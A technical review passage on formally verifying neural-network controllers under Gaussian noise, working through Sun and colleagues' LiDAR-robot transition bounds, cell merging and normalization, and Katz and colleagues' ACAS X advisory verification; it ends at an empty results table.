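The means that satisfy all the shifted inequalities form the augmented set of the cell at level q. Sun and colleagues adapt this construction from Blackmore, Ono and Williams's work on path planning under uncertainty. The set is convex because it is an intersection of half-planes. If the mean lies outside it, at least one face probability is below q, so the probability of landing in the cell is too.

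In the one-dimensional example, the cell R runs from 1 to 2 and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. For q = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(q) is −0.67, so each end moves outwards by 0.34 and the augmented set runs from 0.66 to 2.34. For q = 0.5, the augmented set is the cell itself. For q = 0.8, both ends move inwards and the set runs from 1.42 to 1.58. Above q = 0.84, the set is empty.

The graph also needs nodes for the obstacles and for the space outside the workspace, since noise can carry the robot into either. A convex obstacle is a cell like any other. The space outside a convex workspace isn't convex, but half-planes, one beyond each wall, cover it. The bound is exact for a half-plane, because a half-plane has only one face.

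### The query

Bounding the chance of a transition then reduces to checking whether the start cell contains a position from which the mean of the next position falls in the target's augmented set. Sun and colleagues write this as a list of constraints on the position x, the laser reading d, the control input u, the mean m, and the input t and output h of every neuron.

| Constraint | What it requires |
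|---|---|
| x is in Sᵢ | The robot is somewhere in the start cell |
| m is in the augmented set of Sⱼ at level q | The mean satisfies every shifted face of the target |
| m = Ax + Bu | The mean follows from the dynamics |
| d = Pᵢx + Qᵢ | The laser reading follows the affine formula for the start cell |
| t₁ = W₁d + b₁, t₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, t₃ = W₃h₂ + b₃ | Each hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the layer before it |
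| u = W₄h₃ + b₄ | The control input is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer |
| If a neuron is on: h = t and t ≥ 0 | The neuron outputs its input unchanged |
| If a neuron is off: h = 0 and t < 0 | The neuron outputs zero |

The published version of the method contains two misprints that matter for implementation. Its target constraint uses the index of the start cell instead of the target cell, which is given correctly in the thesis behind the work, *Formal Verification of Stochastic ReLU Neural Network Control System* (Sun, 2020). The printed algorithm for the search described below also averages the lower limit with itself, when it should average the lower and upper limits.

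Everything in the table is linear except the choice between on and off for each neuron. Once those choices are fixed, a linear programming solver can quickly decide whether any position satisfies the constraints. But with 32 neurons, there are 2³² combinations.

Satisfiability modulo convex optimization divides the work between two solvers. The first works only with true-or-false variables and generates a complete list of on and off states, without using the weights or the dynamics. The second, a convex solver, checks whether any position is compatible with that list. If one is, the query is satisfiable and the search ends. Otherwise, the convex solver extracts a small set of constraints that contradict each other, and the first solver excludes that combination from later lists.

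In the two-neuron controller u = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), the second neuron can't be on while the first is off. If the same two neurons belonged to a network of 32, that one contradiction would rule out 2³⁰ activation patterns, a quarter of the total, without checking them one by one. If no pattern remains, no position satisfies the constraints and the query is unsatisfiable.

A more common approach is mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each neuron's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1. It usually encodes the condition "if the neuron is off" by adding a very large constant to a constraint, and Sun, Khedr and Shoukry warn that such constants cause numerical errors. They also cite evidence that satisfiability modulo convex optimization works better with many true-or-false variables.

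### The binary search

If the query is unsatisfiable, no position in the start cell has its next mean inside the augmented set, so q is an upper bound on the probability of landing in the target from any position in the cell. Sun and colleagues find a small upper bound by binary search on q, starting with the limits 0 and 1. If the query at the midpoint is unsatisfiable, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit, and otherwise it becomes the new lower limit. They stop when the gap between the limits is no larger than a chosen precision, and return the upper limit.

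In the one-dimensional example, the means from M lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Bounding the chance of moving from M to R takes seven queries at a precision of 0.01.

| q | Smallest mean in the augmented set | Query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.125 | 0.42 | satisfiable |
| 0.1875 | 0.56 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.1563 | 0.495 | satisfiable |
| 0.1719 | 0.53 | unsatisfiable |
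| 0.1641 | 0.51 | unsatisfiable |

The search returns 0.1641, while the true maximum is 0.1573. The exact value of the face-wise bound here is 0.1587, so the bound accounts for 0.0014 of the 0.0068 difference. The rest comes from stopping the search early.

The returned value is a sound upper bound because either the query was unsatisfiable at that value or the value is 1. A satisfiable query shows only that every face probability can reach q at the same position. The probability of landing in the cell may still be much lower, so the lower limit of the search can't serve as a lower bound on it, and the graph has no lower transition bounds.

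### How loose the face-wise bound is

In the last example, the face-wise bound was almost exact because only one face mattered. From a mean of 0.5, the robot is unlikely to reach 1 and extremely unlikely to overshoot 2. When several faces are likely to be violated, the smallest face probability accounts for only one of them.

The following figures assume that the target cell is a unit square and that the noise in the two directions is independent and equally strong. The true probability is then the product of two one-dimensional probabilities. Sun and colleagues' test used noise of N(0, 3), which has a standard deviation of √3 if the 3 is a variance.

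| Position of the mean | Bound, s.d. 0.5 | True, s.d. 0.5 | Bound, s.d. √3 | True, s.d. √3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the target | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Centre of the square beside it | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Centre of the square diagonally opposite | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

With the mean at the centre of the target cell, the robot is equally likely to cross each face. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of being on the correct side of any one face is 0.84, but the probability of being on the correct side of all four is 0.683², or 0.47. At a standard deviation of √3, the cell is small compared with the noise, and the robot is on the correct side of any one face 61 per cent of the time but lands in the cell only 5 per cent of the time, so the bound is twelve times too high.

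The errors add up across cells. On a grid of unit squares with the stronger noise, the bounds for the square containing the mean and its eight neighbours add up to 3.7, although the robot lands in one of these nine squares only 38 per cent of the time. This excess occurs even for a single known mean, and it grows when each bound may come from a different position in the start cell. Sun and colleagues reduce it afterwards by merging distant cells and limiting the total probability to one.

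The effect on a real partition depends on how wide the cells are relative to the noise. Splitting a cell tightens the bound because the states within each new cell are more alike, but the new cells are also smaller targets, for which the face-wise bound is looser. As a target square shrinks around the mean, the true probability of landing in it tends to 0, while the face-wise bound tends to 0.5. Smaller cells always helped in the one-dimensional example because the transition probabilities there were exact.

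When a cell has parallel faces, a tighter bound takes almost no extra computation. The probability of landing between two parallel lines is at least q exactly when the mean is within a certain distance of the line halfway between them, which is again a pair of linear constraints. With the mean at the centre of the square, this lowers the bound from 0.84 to 0.68 for the weaker noise and from 0.61 to 0.23 for the stronger.

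One could also use the true probability instead of the face-wise bound. For Gaussian noise, the set of means for which the robot lands in a convex cell with probability at least q is convex, so a convex solver can in principle handle it. However, the set's boundary is curved, and for a general polygon each evaluation of the probability needs numerical integration. The face-wise bound avoids both problems by keeping every constraint linear.

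### The number of queries

Without noise, most pairs of cells need no edge. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry save time by grouping cells into a coarser partition based on only a few of the laser directions. If the robot can't move from a cell into a group, a single query removes the edges from that cell to every cell in the group.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no transition between cells can be ruled out. An abstraction with 100 cells has 10,000 ordered pairs, including each cell paired with itself. Bounding the transition probability to within 0.01 takes seven halvings per pair, with one query each, for a total of 70,000 queries.

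The noise-free queries differ only in the target set, so their running times give a rough estimate. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry report 0.39 seconds per query for a network with 32 neurons in three layers, after a preparation step that finds contradictory neuron states for each start cell. Without that step, the query took 389 seconds. At these speeds, 70,000 queries would take about seven and a half hours with preparation and ten months without it.

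The preparation works because very few activation patterns are possible within one cell. The 32-neuron, three-layer network had only five in the cell tested. But preparation time rises steeply with depth and size. For a single cell, it took 5.7 seconds for that network, 53 seconds for one with 62 neurons in two layers, and three and a half hours for one with 62 neurons in three layers.

The binary search also uses most of its queries on the least interesting pairs, running all seven even for two cells at opposite ends of the workspace. Sun's thesis uses a simpler search that starts at q = 0 and raises q by 0.01 until the query is unsatisfiable. This takes only two queries for a distant pair, and fewer than the binary search whenever the bound is 0.05 or less.

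The precision of the binary search affects the final guarantee more than it affects the amount of computation. After seven halvings, the smallest value the search can return is 1/128, or 0.0078, even if the true probability is one in a billion. If the workspace contains ten unsafe cells, all far from the robot, the bounds then allow a 7.8 per cent chance of failure at every step, or nearly 40 per cent over six steps. Twenty halvings would lower the smallest value to about one in a million and take less than three times as much computation.

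The search isn't necessary, because the shifted inequalities are jointly linear in the mean and Φ⁻¹(q). For a given activation pattern, one linear program can maximise Φ⁻¹(q) and give the exact face-wise bound. If the preparation has listed the five possible patterns for a cell, five small linear programs replace the seven queries. For 100 cells with five patterns each, that makes 50,000 linear programs, none of which involves a search over neuron states.

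### Network bounding tools in 2025 and 2026

Since Sun and colleagues' work, many tools for bounding network outputs have switched from first deciding which neurons are on to enclosing each undecided neuron's output between two straight lines. This gives a looser bound very quickly, and the tools then split the problem only where the bound is too loose.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind one of the leading verification tools. Suppose a neuron's input t lies between −1 and 3. Its output max(0, t) is at most 0.75(t + 1) and at least αt, for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line is least accurate at t = 0, where it gives 0.75 instead of 0. By substituting such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, the tool obtains two linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below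 on a box of inputs. If the tool cuts the box into smaller ones, many neurons are always on or always off within each box, which closes the gap between the lines for those neurons. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

The robot's query needs some rewriting for alpha-beta-CROWN, which proves statements about every point in a box, whereas the cells are polygons. One can put a box around the start cell and use the tool to try to prove that every point in the box either violates a face of the start cell or has a next-state mean that violates a shifted face of the target. The tool accepts such either-or statements. The affine laser formula is wrong for points in the box but outside the cell, but these points already satisfy the first condition, so the error doesn't affect the proof. A proof means that the original query is unsatisfiable. If the tool runs out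 of time, the search must treat the query as satisfiable, which loosens the bound but keeps it sound.

The tool can also return the two linear functions that enclose all the next-state means from a start cell. A simple formula or a small optimisation then gives the bound for each target, without a separate query for each pair of cells. For 100 cells, this takes 100 analyses of the network instead of 70,000 queries. The interval models of Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, described earlier, already work this way.

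Published tests of closed-loop tools mostly concern bounded disturbances. *Closing the Loop* introduces the tool CLIPPER, which bounds both the dynamics and the network between linear functions and decides at each point which of the two to split. The paper tests it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for systems with neural controllers. CLIPPER produced a result for ten, certifying six of the eight whose specifications hold and computing reachable sets for all four whose specifications fail. CORA, the best of the existing tools, handled eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four.

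Two tools based on mixed-integer programming, the approach closest to the robot's query, supported only four of the 12 problems, mainly because they require ReLU controllers. CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than both. On a vehicle model with four state variables and 50 steps, it took 79 seconds, while the other two tools took 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CLIPPER could not solve a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with four.

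These problems are harder than the robot's query in that they require following a set of states through 10 to 50 steps, and the overestimates accumulate. A transition bound only has to cover one step, because the graph accounts for the rest of the horizon. But the graph requires a bound for every pair of cells, while a competition problem requires only one proof.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers Gaussian noise, but the noise acts on the network's input. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to prove that all outputs from a box are safe, or that all are unsafe. The total Gaussian probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. Random samples help choose where to split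 the boxes, but the limits don't depend on them. The paper reports speed-ups of up to ten times over basic splitting, in tests on networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing.

For the robot, this method would account for errors in the laser readings, which Sun and colleagues' model leaves out. It would cover small random errors in each measured distance, but would cover the missing rays that made the racing cars crash only if the assumed distribution included sudden jumps from a nearby wall to open space.

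## The same robot: from transition bounds to a bound on collision

With a transition bound P̂(i, j) on every edge of the robot's graph, bounding the risk over several steps becomes arithmetic. Sun and colleagues start with the simplest rule. Let Uₖ(j) be an upper bound on the probability of failure k steps ahead, valid for every state in cell Sⱼ. U₀ is 1 for any cell that contains an unsafe state and 0 for all others, and each further step gives

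Uₖ₊₁(i) = Σⱼ P̂(i, j) × Uₖ(j)

This is the sum of all upper bounds, which gave 0.0098 for two steps in the one-dimensional example.

The published formula has the wrong index. It multiplies each transition bound by Uₖ(i), the failure bound of the start cell. Since a safe cell's failure bound starts at zero, a program that followed the printed formula would keep it at zero and certify any controller. The last line of the accompanying proof has the right failure bound but reverses the transition, using P̂(j, i). Sun's thesis contains the same errors.

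Even the correct rule gives a loose bound on a coarse partition. As in the one-dimensional example, it assigns the worst state's risk to every state in a successor cell, and it uses each edge's maximum probability even when those maxima occur at different positions in the start cell. In a long corridor cell, a robot may be likely to move left from the left end and right from the right end, and the sum counts both probabilities in full.

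The face-wise transition bounds make this worse. For unit squares and noise with a standard deviation of √3, the bounds on the nine squares around the robot added up to 3.7. If those squares all had the same failure bound, one step of the recursion would multiply it by at least 3.7, and a bound of 0.02 would pass 1 after three steps.

### Merging two distant cells

Merging removes some of the double counting in the corridor example. Take a start cell Sₒ, two of its successors Sᵢ and Sⱼ, and a small threshold p. If the mean lies outside a cell's augmented set at level p, the robot lands in that cell with probability below p.

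Suppose the augmented sets of Sᵢ and Sⱼ at level p don't overlap. The mean of the robot's next position can then lie in at most one of them. If it lies in the set of Sᵢ, the robot lands in Sᵢ with probability at most P̂(o, i) and in Sⱼ with probability below p. The same holds with the two cells swapped. If the mean lies in neither set, both probabilities are below p. In every case, the probability of landing in one cell or the other is at most

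max( max(P̂(o, i), P̂(o, j)) + p, 2p )

Sun and colleagues replace the two edges from Sₒ with a single edge to a merged node that carries this bound. When both original bounds are large and p is small, the merged bound is little more than half their sum.

In the one-dimensional example, the cells L and R each had an upper bound of 0.1573 from M. At p = 0.03, the augmented set of R runs from 0.06 to 2.94 and that of L from −2.94 to −0.06, so they don't overlap. The joint bound is 0.1573 + 0.03 = 0.1873, compared with 0.3146 for the two edges separately. If M receives only the probability that remains, the two-step bound becomes

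0.00135 + 0.1873 × 0.02275 + 0.8114 × 0.00135 = 0.0067

A smaller threshold p gives a smaller joint bound but larger augmented sets. Here the sets meet at zero when p falls to 0.0228, so no choice of p brings the two-step bound below about 0.0066.

For the robot, two cells with parallel facing sides qualify only if the gap between them is more than 2σΦ⁻¹(1 − p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = √3 and p = 0.05, the gap must exceed 5.7 units. This test is stricter than the proof requires, because only the mean next states that the robot can reach from Sₒ matter. It would be enough to show that none of them lies in both augmented sets. The query behind the transition bounds could check this if it required membership of both sets at once, but that would take one query for each start cell and pair of successors. The stricter test doesn't involve the network or the start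 cell, so 100 cells need only 4,950 small linear programs.

Merging can loosen the collision bound, because the merged node must take the larger of the two failure bounds in case the robot landed in the more dangerous cell. Suppose the transition bounds are 0.3 and 0.1, the failure bounds are 0.01 and 0.5, and p is 0.05. Separately, the two edges contribute 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.053. Merged, they contribute 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Sun and colleagues therefore merge two cells only if the merged term is smaller than the sum of the terms it replaces. The thesis merges every eligible pair once, before the recursion begins, without this check.

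For two equally dangerous cells, the condition holds exactly when the smaller transition bound is above p. When it holds, one position in the start cell must put the mean in one augmented set, and another position must put it in the other set. Merging therefore helps when the start cells are too large, and its benefit disappears as they shrink.

### When lower bounds do better

The interval chain gave 0.0061 for the same two steps without merging, because its lower bound on M left at most 0.1587 for L and R together, less than the 0.1873 that merging allows. Merging would give a tighter bound only if the lower bound on M fell below about 0.811.

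This happens as soon as several cells share the middle. Suppose the next means from a start cell elsewhere cover the same range, from −0.5 to 0.5, and the landing cell M is cut in two at zero. The right half is least likely when the mean is −0.5, and the left half when it is 0.5. Each half therefore has a lower bound of only 0.1573, although the probability of landing in one of the two halves is at least 0.84 from every state in the start cell. These lower bounds leave enough probability for both L and R to reach their upper bounds. The two-step bound is 0.0094 with the lower bounds and 0.0067 with merging.

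If we keep cutting the landing cells, the lower bounds add up to the overlap between the two Gaussian curves centred on the extreme means, which is

2Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

where Δ is the distance between those means. In the example this is 0.32. If a start cell spreads its next means over six standard deviations of the noise, the overlap is 0.003 and the lower bounds are practically useless. A robot facing an obstacle can easily produce such a spread, because the controller may steer left from one side of the cell and right from the other. Merging is designed for exactly this case. In the robot's graph it also has no competition, since the graph contains no lower bounds.

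Gracia and Lahijanian put upper and lower limits on the probability of reaching each group of cells, which makes their joint bounds more general than merging. The groups may overlap, which makes the bounds tighter but rules out the sorting trick, so each cell needs a linear program at every step. They also propose a model that avoids these programs. It divides the noise into pieces of known probability. For each piece, an imagined adversary picks the worst cell that the system could reach from the start cell with that noise.

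On a two-dimensional vehicle model with 901 abstract states, the average gap between the lower and upper probabilities of reaching a goal safely was 0.156 with ordinary intervals, 0.099 with overlapping groups and 0.083 with the noise-based model. Building the abstraction and computing the controller took 0.9, 5.6 and 0.8 minutes respectively. On a three-dimensional vehicle model with 27,001 abstract states, computing the controller took 4.7 minutes with ordinary intervals, almost six hours with overlapping groups and 10.6 minutes with the noise-based model.

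But the noise-based model doesn't replace merging. In the one-dimensional example, noise above 0.5 can carry the state x = 1 into R, and noise below −0.5 can carry x = −1 into L. The adversary may choose a different starting state for each piece of noise, so it sends probability 0.317 out of M, twice what any single state sends. The two-step bound is then about 0.012, however finely we divide the noise. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that their model is at least as tight as intervals computed from the same division of the noise, but the one-dimensional example uses exact intervals, which are tighter than those. Merging does better here because it accounts for the robot starting each step in one place.

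### Merging more than two cells

Sun and colleagues repeat the merging until no eligible pair is left. But the proof covers only the merging of two ordinary cells. A merged pair is not convex, and they define augmented sets only for convex cells.

Outside the union of two cells' augmented sets, the robot may land in each cell with probability just under p, so the bound on landing in the pair is 2p. The union therefore can't serve as the merged node's augmented set, which requires a bound of p. Suppose three cells have transition bounds 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and their augmented sets at p = 0.05 are pairwise disjoint. Merging the first two gives a bound of 0.15, and applying the two-cell formula again gives max(0.15, 0.4) + 0.05 = 0.45. But we can justify only 0.50, because a mean in the third cell's augmented set allows a probability of up to 0.4 for that cell and almost 0.05 for each of the others.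 With Gaussian noise the true probability would probably stay below 0.45, since a mean that makes one cell likely tends to be far from the other two, but a sound method would have to prove this.

The repair is simple. If n successors have augmented sets at level p that are disjoint in every pair, the mean lies in at most one of them, and the probability of landing in any of the n cells is at most

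max(largest transition bound, p) + (n − 1)p

Each extra cell costs another p. A program that keeps this count stays sound in whatever order it merges the cells.

Every successor must also remain covered by at least one edge. If a program merges Sᵢ with Sⱼ and later with another cell, it counts Sᵢ twice, which loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Deleting the edge to a cell that no merged node contains would be unsound. Because the choice of merges depends on the current failure bounds, the program must choose them again at every step. The paper's algorithm does this by returning to the original graph.

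Another misprint in the printed algorithm can make the bound too low. The test for merging leaves out the words "is empty" after the intersection of the two augmented sets, so a program that followed it would merge the pairs whose sets overlap. In the one-dimensional example, it could merge M with R and bound their joint probability by 0.9545 + 0.03 = 0.9845. But from x = 1, the system lands in one of them with probability 0.9973, which is higher than that bound.

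### Normalization

The total probability can still exceed one after merging. Sun and colleagues handle this with what they call transition probability normalization, which is worst-case allocation with every lower bound set to zero. They acknowledge that it is similar to the rule in Lahijanian and colleagues' 2015 interval method.

The result is a weighted average of failure bounds, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. With nine equally dangerous squares, a failure bound of 0.02 now stays at 0.02 instead of growing by a factor of 3.7 at each step.

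The table below compares the rules for the one-dimensional example, starting anywhere in M. The row with merging uses p = 0.03 and merges L with R only for starts in M, because for starts in L or R the merged term would be larger than the sum.

| Rule | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all upper bounds | 0.0098 | 0.28 |
| Normalization | 0.0094 | 0.082 |
| Merging, then normalization | 0.0067 | 0.061 |
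| Allocation with lower and upper bounds | 0.0061 | 0.055 |
| True value for the worst state | 0.0022 | below 0.007 |

Normalization makes little difference over two steps and a large one over ten, while merging helps at both horizons.

Sun and colleagues guarantee that merging followed by normalization is at least as tight as the plain sum, but it can be looser than normalization alone. For example, if two cells have transition bounds of 0.5 and 0.6 and failure bounds of 0.5 and 0.3, and all other successors have a failure bound of 0.25, normalization alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. With p = 0.05, the merged term is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, which is below the 0.43 it replaces, so the condition for merging holds. But the remaining 0.35 of the probability now goes to the other successors, which brings the total to 0.4125. Both results are sound, so a program can compute both and keep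 the smaller.

Normalization is also sensitive to how the graph represents obstacles. For example, a robot's next mean might be at the centre of a unit square, with a wall along one side made up of three unit squares. At a standard deviation of √3, the face-wise bound for each wall square is 0.39. These bounds sum to more than one, so normalization assigns all the probability to the wall, and the failure bound is 1 after one step. If the wall is a single rectangular node, its bound is 0.39. The true probability of landing in the wall is 0.12. There is no need to distinguish between parts of an obstacle, so the graph should represent each obstacle by as few convex pieces as possible.

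### Cutting a cell at its worst state

Sun and colleagues also refine the partition by splitting cells, and they use the queries they have already solved to choose where to cut. The last satisfiable query for a pair of cells returns a position X in the start cell from which the face-wise bound is nearly attained. They place a hyperplane (in the plane, a straight line) through X, perpendicular to the line from X to the mean of the robot's next position. They then shift the hyperplane away from the worst positions, so that all of these lie on one side. The transition bound falls for the part without these positions and stays the same for the part that contains them. This assumes that the near-worst positions lie together on one side of the cut, which may not hold for a controller with several activation regions.

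In the one-dimensional example, the worst state in M for moving to R is x = 1. If we move the cut from x = 1 to zero, the right half keeps its bound of 0.1573, but the left half's bound falls to 0.0227. The bounds for L are the mirror image. With normalization alone, the two-step bound from M drops from 0.0094 to 0.0066, the same bound that merging gives with its best threshold.

Sun and colleagues, who call their method a heuristic, say to shift the hyperplane until the bound for one of the parts is as small as possible. Taken literally, this rule makes that part very small, since the largest probability over a set of positions cannot rise as the set shrinks. Moving the hyperplane from x = 0 to x = −0.5 would lower the bound for the left part to 0.006, but that part would contain only a quarter of the cell. A usable rule needs a minimum size for the parts or a measure of how much the split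 improves the whole graph.

They also state, without proof, that splitting a cell never raises the failure bounds of its two parts at the next step. That is correct as long as the successors and their bounds stay the same. But the split cell is also a successor of other cells, and usually of itself. With the mean at the centre of a unit square and a standard deviation of √3, the face-wise bound for the whole square is 0.61. If we cut the square in half through the centre, each half has a bound of 0.50, and the two add up to 1. A cell that often leads to this square may therefore have a higher failure bound after the split. To prevent this, a program can keep 0.61 as a joint bound on the two halves, as merging does for distant cells.

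Each cut also requires new queries. Splitting one of 100 cells creates 400 new ordered pairs, and at seven halvings per pair, these take 2,800 queries. The formula for the laser readings remains valid in both parts, so the new queries have the same form as the old ones.

### Failure at step k and failure by step k

In the abstract, Sun and colleagues promise starting states from which the robot will not reach an unsafe configuration "within a specified time horizon", and they kept this wording in the version published at a robotics conference in 2022. But their formal definition covers only the probability that the robot is in an unsafe state at exactly step k.

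The difference was small in the two-step strip example, but it can grow with the horizon. Suppose the robot lands in an obstacle with probability 0.05 at each step, wherever it is. The probability of being in an obstacle at step 9 is then 0.05, but the probability of having hit one by step 9 is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 0.37.

The recursion as stated applies to every cell, including unsafe ones, so after the first step the failure bound of an obstacle is no longer fixed at 1. It depends instead on where the robot might go from inside the obstacle, which the model cannot sensibly describe because laser readings have no meaning inside a wall.

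Making the unsafe nodes absorbing closes the gap, because Uₖ then stays at 1 for them. Lahijanian and colleagues already do this for specifications with a time limit. After each step, they reset the value of every target state to 1 and re-rank all the states before the next step. If the target is the unsafe set, their upper value bounds the probability of reaching it within k steps. The same reset works for the robot, since merging and normalization concern only one step from a safe cell and are valid for any failure bounds on the successors. The reset can raise the bounds but never lower them, so the published bounds can't be read as bounds on collision within the horizon.

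### The simulated robot

Sun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on their point robot, with noise N(0, 3) and a 32-neuron controller that steers towards a fixed goal using only the LiDAR readings. (The thesis prints the equation of motion without the current position, which would describe a robot that jumps to wherever the network's output points.)

The paper computes failure bounds for every cell at horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps and compares them with those from the 2015 interval method. Its bounds are tighter at all three horizons on this coarse partition, but the interval method's bounds are tighter in the one-dimensional example. The interval method may do worse on the robot because the mean next state varies so widely within each large cell that the method's lower bounds have almost no effect.

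Another explanation is that the comparison didn't use informative lower bounds. The 2015 method needs a lower and an upper bound on every transition, but the query for the neural controller provides only upper bounds, and Sun and colleagues don't explain where the lower bounds came from. If the lower bounds were set to zero, the interval method reduces to normalization, and the comparison measures only what merging adds. It would then show that merging helps on this map, but not that the new method is better than an interval chain with good lower bounds.

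Sun and colleagues also compare merging and refinement, separately and together, with the plain sum, and report that all three gave noticeably tighter bounds. To refine the graph, they split only the largest cell near the centre of the workspace. The bounds are for step 6, although the caption also mentions a horizon of 7.

They then simulated about 10,000 runs from a cell next to the one they had split and counted how many violated the safety requirement. At every horizon they tested, all the computed bounds were above the simulated frequency, and the bounds with both merging and refinement were the closest. The gap widened as the horizon grew, as in the one-dimensional example.

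This comparison can expose a badly wrong bound, but it cannot certify that the bounds are correct, although Sun and colleagues say it does. Soundness has to come from the proofs. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point, so the frequency is accurate enough for a rough check. But it is an average over the simulated starting positions, while the bound must hold for the worst position in the cell. A loose bound would also pass the test even if it contained a small error, such as the missing p in repeated merging.

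The results appear only as coloured maps of the workspace and a graph for the one cell, with no table of bounds, so readers can't tell how many cells would meet a requirement of, for example, 5 per cent at nine steps, or how much of the improvement occurs in cells that are dangerous anyway. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives running times or the number of cells. The number of cells matters most for judging how much computation the method needs, because the number of queries grows with its square.

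## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network that chooses among nine advisories

The LiDAR robot's network can output any control input in a continuous range, so bounding its moves takes a search for every pair of cells. A collision-avoidance system instead gives the pilot one of a few fixed instructions, called advisories. A proof then only requires finding which advisories the network could issue somewhere in each cell, which takes one analysis of the network per cell.

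In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) verify networks loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems that look up their advisories in a large numeric table. Networks trained to imitate such a table need about a thousandth of the storage. Each network has four inputs: the altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to one's own, the vertical rates of both aircraft, and the time τ until their horizontal separation falls below 500 ft. Altitude differences go up to 8,000 ft, vertical rates up to 100 ft/s and τ up to 40 seconds.

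The best advisory depends on the previous one, so the system uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons and nine outputs, which estimate the value of each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the highest value. The mildest is "clear of conflict", followed by "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, or to strengthen an existing climb or descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min.

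A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. In the model, a state is unsafe if τ = 0 and the altitude difference is below 100 ft. Since τ falls by one each second, it also gives the number of steps left, so a run that starts at τ = 40 ends after 40 steps.

### One update, with numbers

Katz and colleagues explain their method with an agent on a slippery square that has a pit in the middle. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It goes one unit in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and one unit in each of the other directions with probability 0.1.

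First, a network verifier lists the actions that the network could choose somewhere in each cell. If the verifier can't rule out an action, the action stays on the list. The model checker then computes a failure bound U(c) for each cell c:

U(c) = max over listed actions a of Σᵢ pᵢ(a) × (largest U among the cells that outcome i can reach from c)

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability of outcome i after action a. Every cell that overlaps the pit has U = 1.

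The table below gives the example's bounds on the cells within reach of one cell. Katz and colleagues print the four pairs of numbers without labels, so the table matches them to the moves in the order the moves appear in the paper.

| Outcome | Lowest bound within reach | Highest bound within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One unit up | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One unit down | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| One unit left | 0.12 | 0.13 |
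| One unit right | 0.00 | 0.02 |

If "up" is the only listed action, the new bound is

0.7 × 0.00 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.028

If the verifier also lists "left", the update has to consider that action too:

0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.00 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.106

The whole cell then gets the bound 0.106, even if the network chooses "left" only in one small corner.

The update is sound because the network's action at any point in the cell is on the list, and each outcome lands in one of the cells considered. The outcome probabilities are known and add up to one, so they don't need to be normalized. As in Gracia and Lahijanian's noise-based model, each outcome may use a different starting point in the cell, which loosens the bound.

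The printed algorithm contains an error that would invalidate the proof, though the equation in the text is correct. The algorithm looks up the worst action in a successor cell using the starting cell's action list, so it could miss the successor's most dangerous action.

### Two errors and their remedies

The example shows both ways in which the method overstates the risk. At a point where the network chooses "up", policy over-approximation raises the bound from 0.028 to 0.106, because the bound allows for an action that the network doesn't take there. The method also assumes worst-case transitions, sending each outcome to the cell within reach that has the highest bound. Using the lowest bounds instead would give 0.015 for "up", so this assumption accounts for up to 0.013 of the 0.028.

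Katz and colleagues reduce policy over-approximation before they compute any probabilities. They start with a single cell that covers the whole input space and run ReluVal, a verifier that worked quickly on these networks. If the cell has more than one possible advisory and is larger than a minimum size, they split it and repeat. This produces small cells along the boundaries between advisories and leaves large regions with a single advisory unsplit.

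The simple way to split a cell is to halve it in all four dimensions, which creates 16 new cells. The "informed" way first evaluates the network at the cell's 16 corners, which takes much less computation than a proof. If two corners give different advisories, the cell has more than one, and the program can split it without calling the verifier. It splits only along dimensions in which neighbouring corners disagree. If all the corners agree, the program still has to call the verifier, because the advisory could differ inside the cell.

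| Way of splitting | Intruder's vertical rate fixed | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cells of the minimum size | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| All dimensions | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Informed | 5.5 s | 656 s |

These times cover only listing the advisories, on one processor. The complete analysis of the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores, so nearly all the computation went into calculating the probabilities.

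Even with the advisories known precisely, the adaptive partition alone gave a failure bound of 1 at τ = 40 in a smaller version of the problem, with the intruder's vertical rate fixed at a descent of 90 ft/s. To counter worst-case transitions, the program splits more cells while solving. For each outcome, it computes the difference between the highest and lowest failure bounds within reach, and it splits the cell if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. In the example, the largest difference is 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10, for the move down. A similar test splits a cell if its listed advisories lead to very different failure bounds.

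The results for the smaller version, on five cores, show how much depends on the threshold:

| Splitting during solving | Cells | Time | Bound at τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
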